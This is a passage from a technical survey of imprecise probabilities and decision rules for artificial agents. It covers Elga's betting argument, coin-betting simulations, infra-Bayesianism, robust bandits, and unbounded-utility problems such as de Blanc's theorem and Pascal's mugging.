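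As Elga mentions, the correction has a drawback, because a maximin agent that looks ahead will sometimes pay to avoid information. In White's painted coin example, the most the agent would pay for a dollar bet on heads falls from 50 cents to 20 once it sees which side faces up. Suppose it will soon have the chance to buy this bet for 40 cents. It will buy the bet if it hasn't looked at the coin, with an expected gain of 10 cents, but will refuse if it has. Foreseeing this, the agent would pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing the coin.

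The agent can avoid both problems by choosing a whole policy at the start and sticking to it. Among the four combinations in the table, taking neither bet is worse than taking both under every distribution, so all three rules forbid it. Under maximin, the agent takes both. E-admissibility also permits A alone and B alone, because each is best under some distribution in the set. With the painted coin, the policy "look, then buy the bet whatever I see" has an expected gain of 10 cents under every distribution, so the agent has no reason to pay for a blindfold.

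Elga objects that a policy gives the agent no reason to follow it later. Suppose Sally has refused A and now faces B. She cares only about money, and the possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had offered her A, so Elga sees no reason why an earlier plan should make a difference. Resolute choice theorists reply that people who keep to their plans end up better off.

The objection is weaker for an artificial agent. Its designer can choose the policy once, and the machine can then carry it out without reconsidering at each step whether to continue. But the policy needs more memory. Peden and colleagues note that an agent with a single prior can forget its past bets and still avoid a sure loss over time, while an agent that judges whole sequences of choices has to remember which bets it took.

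The last reply is to accept that an agent may refuse both bets. Levi accepted this and denied that a rational agent has to use the same distribution for every decision. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion.

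This may be a fair account of what rationality requires of people, but it doesn't tell a designer how a machine should choose when its rule permits both options. If the machine tosses a fair coin each time, it will refuse both of Elga's bets a quarter of the time. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that agents with imprecise probabilities will bet unpredictably, and uses this against several of the replies to Elga. A designer could make the agent predictable by having it always use the same distribution from its set to break ties. It would then never refuse both bets, but it would also bet exactly like an agent with a single prior. Of the three replies, choosing a policy looks best for a machine, at least where the designer can foresee the kinds of choices it will face.

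### Incomparable actions and the charge of paralysis

Under maximality, two actions are incomparable if each has the higher expected utility under some distribution in the set. Incomparable actions are different from equally good ones. If the bets on heads and tails were equally good, adding a cent to the prize for heads would make the bet on heads better. But if the probability of heads ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the bets remain incomparable after the cent is added, because the bet on tails still has a much higher expected utility when the probability of heads is 0.25.

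Jon Williamson, who has developed calibration methods like those in the previous section, argues that incomparability between options leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent options as incomparable was one of the reasons for using credal sets. An agent can still act when its rule permits several actions, but it has to choose among them without guidance from the rule.

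How often this happens depends on what the agent cares about. No sensible distribution makes walking blindfolded along a motorway safer than using the pavement, so maximality rules out the motorway for an agent trying to avoid injury. It rules out far fewer actions if the agent cares equally about everyone, including people in the distant future. In 2020 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Bed nets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, and through it natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the survival of civilization. The nets are the better choice under some reasonable ways of weighing these effects but not under others, so maximality permits either donation.

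Maximality can permit doing nothing even when the distributions in the set differ only slightly about distant effects. Suppose a programme will save 1,000 lives directly, but it raises the probability of a disaster that would kill a billion people under some distributions and lowers it under others. If the change is at most one in 100,000 either way, the programme's expected effect ranges from 9,000 lives lost to 11,000 saved. Maximality would then permit doing nothing, and would still permit it if the programme saved 9,000 lives directly.

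Some critics reject imprecise beliefs because they can fail to give guidance on which action to choose. Defenders answer that wanting guidance is not evidence for a more precise probability. Someone who has to name a number may say 0.55 without having that degree of belief, just as she may name a suspect under pressure without thinking he did it. If the total consequences of two actions are incomparable, she can still decide between them for other reasons, such as a duty to stop an ongoing atrocity or a rule against harming people. She can also take more time to work out how to decide.

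The main alternative is to aggregate the set by giving each distribution a weight and maximizing expected utility under the average. This applies Lassiter's hierarchical prior to choosing actions. Supporters of aggregation point out that maximality doesn't use most of what the set contains. Suppose a policy will do either good or an equal amount of harm. Maximality permits both adopting and rejecting the policy if the probability of good ranges from 0.49 to 0.99, and also if it ranges from 0.01 to 0.51. With equal weights across each range, the averages are 0.74 and 0.26, so the agent would adopt the policy in the first case and reject it in the second.

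Supporters of aggregation also cite the record of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in political forecasting tournaments. Their exact probabilities beat chance even on questions that seem too uncertain to forecast, so an agent that refused to give exact probabilities might be discarding information. Defenders of imprecision reply that nobody has a comparable record for events centuries away, and that small errors matter more in forecasts of such events.

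They also ask where the weights would come from. Suppose a disaster requires two failures. The first has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and so does the second if the first has happened. The probability of the disaster is then between 0.04 and 0.64, and the midpoint of that range is 0.34. But multiplying the midpoints for the two failures gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both methods treat the ranges evenly, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Critics respond that the endpoints of a credal set are arbitrary too.

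The critics seem to have the better case when an agent must act. Even if its rule permits several actions, the agent will end up doing something, and a rough weighting of the distributions uses information in the set that a coin toss or a habit of doing nothing would not. But if the best action changes from one reasonable weighting to another, as it easily could in the bed-net example, the choice depends more on the weighting than on the evidence. A designer could at least have the agent check several weightings and report when they favor different actions. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung have proposed a compromise in which each distribution has a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the evidence, and the agent plans for the worst case after taking the weights into account.

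### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

One can also test the rules by simulating players who use them to bet. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe simulations in which players bet on a coin whose bias they don't know. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and then bets on the next one or abstains. The computer draws a random number δ between 0 and 1. A ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads costs δ, and a ticket on tails costs 1 − δ. A player that knew the bias would buy heads whenever the probability of heads was above δ, and tails whenever it was below.

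Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, which landed heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. All players faced the same tosses and prices. One player, Stan, had a single flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and maximized its expected winnings. The others had sets of priors, ranging from strongly biased towards tails to strongly biased towards heads, and used nine decision rules.

No imprecise player beat Stan on average profit. Some matched Stan when the coin was not far from fair, but Stan did better than all of them when the coin was strongly biased. Stan was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, which is more surprising because caution is supposed to be the strength of imprecise players. The imprecise players that abstained when unsure missed profitable early bets, so they had no winnings to cover later losses.

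A worked example from Peden and colleagues shows how the wide set goes wrong. The coin lands heads 90% of the time, the players have seen eight heads in nine tosses, and a ticket on heads costs 0.7. The set-based players use the Optimist rule, which weights an action's highest expected payoff by 3/4 and its lowest by 1/4. In earlier tests, this rule did best among the rules for imprecise players. In the calibration row, the player applies the same rule to a 50% confidence interval.

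| Player | Probability of heads | Value of betting on heads | Value of betting on tails | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Heads |
| Stan | 0.82 | 0.12 | −0.12 | Heads |
| Wide set | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.39 | Tails |
| Alpha-cut | 0.74 to 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.56 | Tails |
| Calibration | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.21 | −0.09 | Heads |

The wide set is the one from the previous section, with a strength of 100, so nine tosses barely change its extreme priors. A bet on heads costs 0.7, so it can gain little even if the coin nearly always lands heads. A bet on tails costs only 0.3, and the set still contains distributions that make tails very likely. An agent using the Optimist rule therefore bets on tails, while a maximin agent with the same set would abstain.

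Alpha-cut, which discards distributions that predicted the evidence much worse than the best one did, makes the same mistake. With α at 0.75, it raises the lowest probability of heads to 0.74, but a separate cut when the player considers tails raises the lowest probability of tails from 0.02 to 0.69. Across the 2025 tests, Peden and colleagues found no significant difference in profit between the alpha-cut player and the one that updated its set in the ordinary way. A variant that uses only the interval for whichever side has come up more often did as well as Stan on the strongly biased coins, but it did worse when the probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

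Calibration matched Stan when it used the Optimist rule and 50% confidence intervals. It also did better than the wide set under every decision rule that Peden and colleagues compared. They explain that a 50% interval has much the same effect as a flat prior, and that the Optimist rule removes most of the remaining difference. Calibration players with other settings did less well. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* found that Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them, has the same problem.

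Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a wider set represents ignorance better but leads the player to bet worse. They accept that a narrower set would do better. For example, after eight heads in nine tosses, the bounded set from the previous section, with a strength of 2, gives heads a probability between 0.73 and 0.91. Every distribution in it then favours betting on heads at a price of 0.7, so a player using maximin, E-admissibility or maximality would make the right bet. In this game, at least, the stubborn priors in the wider set cause the bad bets, and a player could avoid them without giving up sets.

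The design also suits Stan. Each coin keeps the same bias throughout a test and the order of the tosses doesn't matter, as Stan's prior assumes. The five biases are spread evenly around 0.5, so a flat prior is also a reasonable summary of the coins. Stan and a set of Beta priors would both do badly on the sequence of doubling blocks, where the agent's forecasts kept going wrong as each new block began. The computer also draws the prices at random. Planning for the worst case makes most sense against an opponent such as a human bookmaker, who could watch how a player bets and set prices to exploit its mistakes.

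## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

In the coin-betting simulations, every distribution in a player's set gave a probability to every possible run of tosses, and the distributions differed only in the coin's bias. A credal set can also represent ignorance about whole features of the world. Suppose a forecaster is sure that it never snows in July where she lives but has no theory about July rain. She can adopt, as a single hypothesis, the set of all weather distributions that give July snow a probability of zero, whatever they imply about rain. This hypothesis can be true even if the real weather is too complicated for her to describe. An agent with hypotheses like this may therefore learn something reliable even when its list doesn't include a full description of its environment.

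### Programs that stop predicting

The universal prior already contains incomplete hypotheses, by accident. Some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture output a few bits and then run forever without outputting more. The probabilities that such a program gives to "the next bit is 0" and "the next bit is 1" add up to less than 1. These programs can't be left out because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains, no algorithm can tell which ones they are, so the mixture's probabilities for the next bit also add up to less than 1.

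In the paper's simplest example, a hypothesis gives each possible first bit a probability of 1/4, each two-bit beginning 1/8, each three-bit beginning 1/16, and so on. Half the probability is missing at the first step, and no more is lost after that. One reading is that the sequence has a 50% chance of ending before it starts, which for an agent would mean death. The other is that the missing half represents ignorance, so that probability could go anywhere. Under the second reading, the hypothesis stands for a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. Across this set, the probability that the first bit is 0 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4.

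Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.25 to a first bit of 0 and 0.25 to a first bit of 1, and the agent gets 4 if the bit is 0 and 10 if it is 1. If the missing half of the probability is the chance that the agent dies, and death has a payoff of 0, the expected payoff is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5. If the missing half represents ignorance about the bit, the worst-case distribution assigns all of it to 0, and the expected payoff is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5.

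The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives the second answer without a search through the set. For payoffs that are never negative, it is

∫ ν(payoff ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards

where ν is the incomplete hypothesis. At each level b, one takes the probability that the payoff reaches b, then adds these up over all levels. In the example, the payoff is certain to reach 4 whichever bit comes, so the first four units count in full. Only a 1 brings the other six, and it has probability 1/4, so they add 1.5. For hypotheses of this kind, the integral always equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, which means that an agent that maximizes it is following maximin.

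The two readings can lead to different choices. In the paper's "perilous" environment, the agent picks action 1 or 2 at every step and gets a reward equal to the number it picked. Each time it picks 2, half the remaining probability goes missing. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always picking 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If missing probability means death, always picking 2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so the agent always picks 1.

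If the agent treats the end of the predictions as ignorance, it assumes that rewards continue and that the worst case is the lowest reward on the scale. When 1 and 2 are the only rewards, each step is worth at least 1 and always picking 2 has a value of 4/3, so the agent now takes the risk. But if the designer adds 0 to the scale, the worst continuation gives no reward and the value drops back to 2/3. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the designer lists a reward that this environment never gives.

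The ignorance reading is easier to compute with. An algorithm that can approximate the payoffs from below can also compute lower bounds on the Choquet integral that rise toward its true value. With more computing time, a program that seemed to have stopped may produce further predictions. These replace an assumed worst case with something at least as good, so the estimate never falls. On the death reading, the estimate can fall if rewards can be negative, because death is treated as an end to losses and further predictions may add more of them.

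The practical gain is modest because the known methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property. The paper also concedes that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, as Solomonoff proposed.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) considers hypotheses that deliberately leave part of the environment undescribed. For example, suppose every second bit in an endless sequence copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, and a process too complex to model chooses the first bit of each pair. A forecaster can still use the set of all distributions under which the copying never fails.

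Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete hypotheses, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true hypothesis on the list, and several can be true at once. The result holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing the bits that the true hypotheses leave unspecified. The method adapts the market in *Logical Induction*. Each hypothesis has its own gamblers, who make money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts conflict with it. The market's prices are the forecasts, and setting them to keep every gambler's profits bounded also pushes them towards each true hypothesis.

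Incomplete hypotheses can also describe faulty instruments. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30% of the time it shows one of them at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointed at. A hypothesis that specifies only these minimum probabilities is true of every process the sensor might observe.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why the forecaster doesn't average over the set, as a Bayesian might, and use the resulting single distribution. The average makes definite predictions about the free bits, and any average a computer can handle depends on the assumption that those bits are simple enough for the computer to model. The incomplete hypothesis places no constraint on them, so they could even be the answers of the aliens' black box that solves the halting problem, which no program in the universal prior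 describes.

Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's mixture does learn to predict the regular bits in an otherwise patternless sequence if it is rescaled to make up for the missing probability. Without the rescaling it can fail. No computer can run the mixture, though, so a designer can't use this result. Kosoy's theorem doesn't address computing time, and it guarantees less than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem because the designer has to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable.

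### A prior over credal sets

Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended this idea from forecasting to action in a framework called infra-Bayesianism. In its basic form, each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. To evaluate a policy, the agent finds the lowest expected reward each hypothesis allows and averages these values, weighted by the prior. It then follows the policy with the highest average. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, this is the usual Bayesian calculation.

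Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show the difference. The bet involves two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of a "yes" answer. An agent called Omega knows the answers, can predict how its opponent will bet, and chooses which question to ask. The opponent may refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his bet doesn't affect the answer. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, or five cents a round, so he bets. Suppose he would say yes to either question.

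| First answer | Second answer | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either question | +1.10 |
| Yes | No | The second | −1 |
| No | Yes | The first | −1 |
| No | No | Either question | −1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a hypothesis that fixes the probabilities of the answers but leaves open how Omega picks the question. Whatever she plans to say, her average loss would equal Bob's under some distribution that the hypothesis allows. Refusing gives her zero under every such distribution, so she refuses.

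Gelb concludes that Bob must either go on losing or adopt an odd theory in which his own bets affect the answers. That theory would save him money, though. A Bayesian whose hypotheses included "I lose three of these bets in four" would soon notice and stop betting. Bob could also toss a coin to decide what to say. If Omega can't predict the coin, he will be right half the time on whichever question it asks, and he really will make five cents a round.

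Ingrid's caution depends on her prior too. Suppose she gives weight w to the hypothesis that leaves Omega's choice open, and the rest to one in which Omega picks at random. Betting is then worth 0.05 − 0.525w, so she bets if w is below about 9.5%. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, so with a bad prior it can lose as much at first as Bob does.

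### Remembering what might have happened

Maximin agents that update each distribution separately can abandon their plans. In White's painted coin example, such an agent plans to look at the coin and then pay 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Once it sees the claim facing up, its lowest probability of heads falls to 0.2, so it refuses to buy the bet.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the formula in a simple finite setting:

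value = λ × E[reward in the branch that happened] + b

The scale λ is the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence. The offset b is what the agent's plan would have earned on average in the branches that the evidence has ruled out, weighted by their probability. (A final step shifts and rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order.)

For the painted coin, let q be a distribution's probability for the claim. Each side had a 50% chance of facing up, so λ is 1/2. The agent planned to buy whichever side it saw, so b is half the expected gain from buying if the negation had faced up.

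| q | Buying now, times λ | Offset b | Total if it buys | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The worst case is now a gain of 10 cents if the agent buys and a loss of 10 cents if it refuses, so it buys, as planned. The distributions that make the bet look bad after this coin flip would have made it look good if the coin had landed the other way, and the offset accounts for that.

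On AXRP, Kosoy gives a starker case called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950. After heads, an agent that has discarded the tails branch refuses to pay. With the offset, the agent still counts the expected $500,000 from tails, so it pays. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore acts as if it had chosen its whole policy at the start, which was also the best reply to Elga for a machine. However, it has to work out what it would have done in situations that can no longer arise.

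The same method handles some predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Kosoy's hypothesis does not specify the prediction, but it treats a wrong prediction as infinitely good for the agent. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction, so the agent takes only the closed box and gets the $1 million.

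This trick fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose the million-dollar box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing shows that the prediction was wrong. Aryal and colleagues ran the standard version with prizes of $10 and $1, and their agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn anything.

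### Learning against an adversary

An agent usually has to find out which hypothesis is true while it acts. Learning theorists study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner pulls one of several arms and sees an outcome whose probabilities depend only on the arm.

Doing well on every hypothesis in a list doesn't guarantee doing well outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which one arm always has a loss of 1 and another always has a loss of 0. Each round, the learner also sees a bit that has no bearing on the loss. Consider a policy that pulls the worse arm for as long as the bits strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the better one. Under any ordinary bandit hypothesis the alternation soon breaks, so the policy wastes only about two rounds on average and is an excellent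 learner by the usual standard. But if the bits always alternate, it pulls the worse arm forever. If the list also contained an incomplete hypothesis that fixed the losses and left the bits open, the policy would no longer meet the standard, because a learner would have to do well whatever the bits were.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* builds that requirement into the problem. Researchers now call the result a robust bandit. The true hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. Every round then goes as follows:

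1. The learner picks an arm.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, and may take account of everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the reward that goes with it.

The learner knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true. Its regret over T rounds is

T × V* − (expected total reward)

where V* is the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis. Suppose arm A always pays at least 0.6 on average, while arm B pays somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Then V* is 0.6. A learner that pulls A every time and earns 0.6 a round has no regret, even if B was paying 0.9 throughout.

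Other theories of learning against an adversary use a stricter benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) reject this benchmark because of an impossibility result. When each round consists of many steps, the unavoidable regret against this benchmark may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Their own benchmark is also less pessimistic than it looks. A learner with low regret on every true hypothesis plans for the worst only where no true hypothesis on the list offers a better guarantee. If the list contains a second true hypothesis, "B always pays at least 0.8", the learner must end up averaging about 0.8 or better.

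For a family of hypotheses defined by linear equations, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a learner whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T, the same rate as for ordinary bandits. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Appel and Kosoy improve the constant in this bound, making it proportional to the number of dimensions needed to specify a hypothesis rather than to the square of that number. They also prove a square-root bound for agents that move through a finite number of states in repeated episodes, with an adversary influencing each move. The best earlier bound for that problem grew as T^(2/3).

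### Which of these learners can a computer run?

Appel and Kosoy don't offer an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, but in October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case. In this case, the arms are the points of a ball of any dimension, and so are the outcomes. The reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the chosen arm with the average outcome. The equations usually leave some directions free, and the adversary decides what happens in those directions.

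The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has found possible. It scores each arm by the worst reward it might bring, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, and plays the arm with the best score. It keeps playing that arm until the average outcome is too far from what the ellipsoid allows, then enlarges the ellipsoid to fit and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T. The learner may never discover all the options that the true hypothesis allows the adversary, but it doesn't need to know about the ones the adversary never uses.

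This learner runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds, T. Its regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner's regret can grow more slowly. Kosoy and Pathak's first version had regret of order T^(2/3). Given their notes, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the improvement reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

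Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. One natural change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of results. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In all of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy for such an agent, but learning is still hard.

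The problem is much easier with only a few arms, because standard algorithms for adversarial bandits then work. But so far, computers can provably learn only a narrow class of large robust problems.

### An arm with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on small problems. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

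In one test, the first of two arms pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm would, while a Bayesian agent that always pulls the first arm can average 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents had put all their probability on one extreme combination of the two payout rates. Aryal and colleagues note that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm. The result is evidence against using overconfident priors, but not for preferring a set of probability distributions to a sensible prior.

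The main experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000, which never happens in safe worlds. The Bayesian agents have a prior for whether the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and plans for the worse case, but it does have an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm. Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for the actual world.

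| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent ties with a Bayesian that has the right prior and does far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. Thompson sampling hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, lowering its median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right prior. It typically spends nearly the whole run on the worse arm, so it never finds out that the better arm has no trap.

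The table has no row for a Bayesian with a moderate prior, which would be the fairest comparison. The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls a trapped arm. If α is the agent's probability that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull, and the other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian that knows which arm pays more will therefore avoid it whenever α is above 4%. With a prior of 50%, or even 5%, that the world is risky, it would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. So the set protects against a prior that is both wrong and very confident, and a designer could get much the same protection by choosing a less confident prior.

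### How pessimistic should the agent be?

Maximin is often criticized as too cautious, and the safe worlds show how much reward that caution can forgo. An infra-Bayesian agent acts as if an opponent controlled everything that its hypothesis leaves open. The trap agent's hypothesis guaranteed no more than 0.3 a round, so the agent did nearly as well as possible by the robust-bandit benchmark, even though it could have earned 0.7 a round in the safe worlds.

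The usual defence is that the agent's list of hypotheses should include better guarantees that the agent can learn. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well but has no good model of people. If its hypothesis places no limits on what people might do, then in the worst case somebody knocks every plate out of its grip, so it has no reason to pick one up. It needs a hypothesis such as "people interfere with at most one plate in fifty". If this hypothesis is on the list and true, the robot can learn to rely on it and wash the plates.

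The designer still has to think of that hypothesis, but it can meet a lower standard. For the classical guarantee of learning to apply, a Bayesian needs a complete description of the kitchen, including the people in it, whereas an infra-Bayesian needs only one statement that is true and strong enough to be worth acting on. This is probably the best argument for the approach. But a list of hypotheses can fall short of the lower standard too. If every hypothesis on it is false, the regret bounds don't apply, and if the only true ones are vague, the agent can satisfy the bounds while achieving very little.

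*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". The square-root bounds for robust bandits came later and are a clear improvement. The paper's other criticism still holds, and it also applies to Bayesian learners. Suppose the agent's first move leads to either permanent bliss or permanent misery, and its two hypotheses disagree about which move leads to which. Then no policy has low regret under both. The robust-bandit bounds avoid this problem because the true hypothesis allows the adversary the same options in every round. No mistake is therefore permanent, but this isn't guaranteed in real environments.

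Within these limits, a designer can choose what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. Appel and Kosoy mention an AI system that manages investments while other traders study its behaviour to profit from it. Planning for the worst makes sense there because a trader who finds a weakness will exploit it. The trap experiment had no such opponent. A random draw decided whether each world was risky, with a fixed probability of 99% or 1%, and an agent with records of earlier worlds could have estimated that probability and used it in an ordinary prior.

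## Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

In the trap experiment, where the trap's penalty was 1,000, a 4% chance of a risky world was enough to make an agent avoid the higher-reward arm. If the penalty had been a million, 0.004% would have been enough. As the stakes grow, ever less probable hypotheses can determine what the agent does, and an agent that gives every hypothesis a positive probability has infinitely many improbable ones.

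Suppose the k-th hypothesis on an agent's list has weight 2^-k, and an action pays 4^k if that hypothesis is true. The first hypothesis contributes 1/2 × 4 = 2 to the action's expected utility, the second contributes 1/4 × 16 = 4, and the next two contribute 8 and 16, so the sum grows without limit. A second action that pays twice as much under every hypothesis is obviously better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so the agent can't rank the two. A third action with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the first also has infinite expected utility. If the odd-numbered hypotheses bring losses instead of gains, the running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10 and never converges, so the action has no expected utility.

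### De Blanc's theorem

A designer could fix this example by making the weights shrink faster. With weights proportional to 8^-k, the contributions halve at each step and the sum is finite. But *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that no such fix works if the list contains every computable environment. The proof assumes that every computable environment that fits the observations has a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the environment's description. The universal prior meets these assumptions because it gives a program of L bits a weight of at least about 2^-L. If the agent's utility is a computable function of its observations, its expected utilities converge only when that function is bounded.

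The proof uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. De Blanc turns each program into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, then runs the program and delivers at least as much utility as the number it outputs. The weights of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of B. The payoff times the weight is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, so the sum of these products can't converge.

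More evidence doesn't help either. These environments predicted the whole history with certainty, so conditionalization never lowers their probability.

In the 2007 version, the agent submits a single input and receives a number. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution is a bounded utility function. Alternatively, the agent could consider fewer environments, have a utility function that depends on something other than its own observations, or have an uncomputable one. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy's expected utility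 is finite.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. The number with four arrows is far larger, but a short program can compute it, so it adds only a few bits to the length of the hypothesis and barely lowers its weight. Yudkowsky worries that an AI using a limited version of Solomonoff's method would pay because it would lack the instinct to dismiss the threat.

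*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in return. Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance of delivering. The expected gain is therefore 10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

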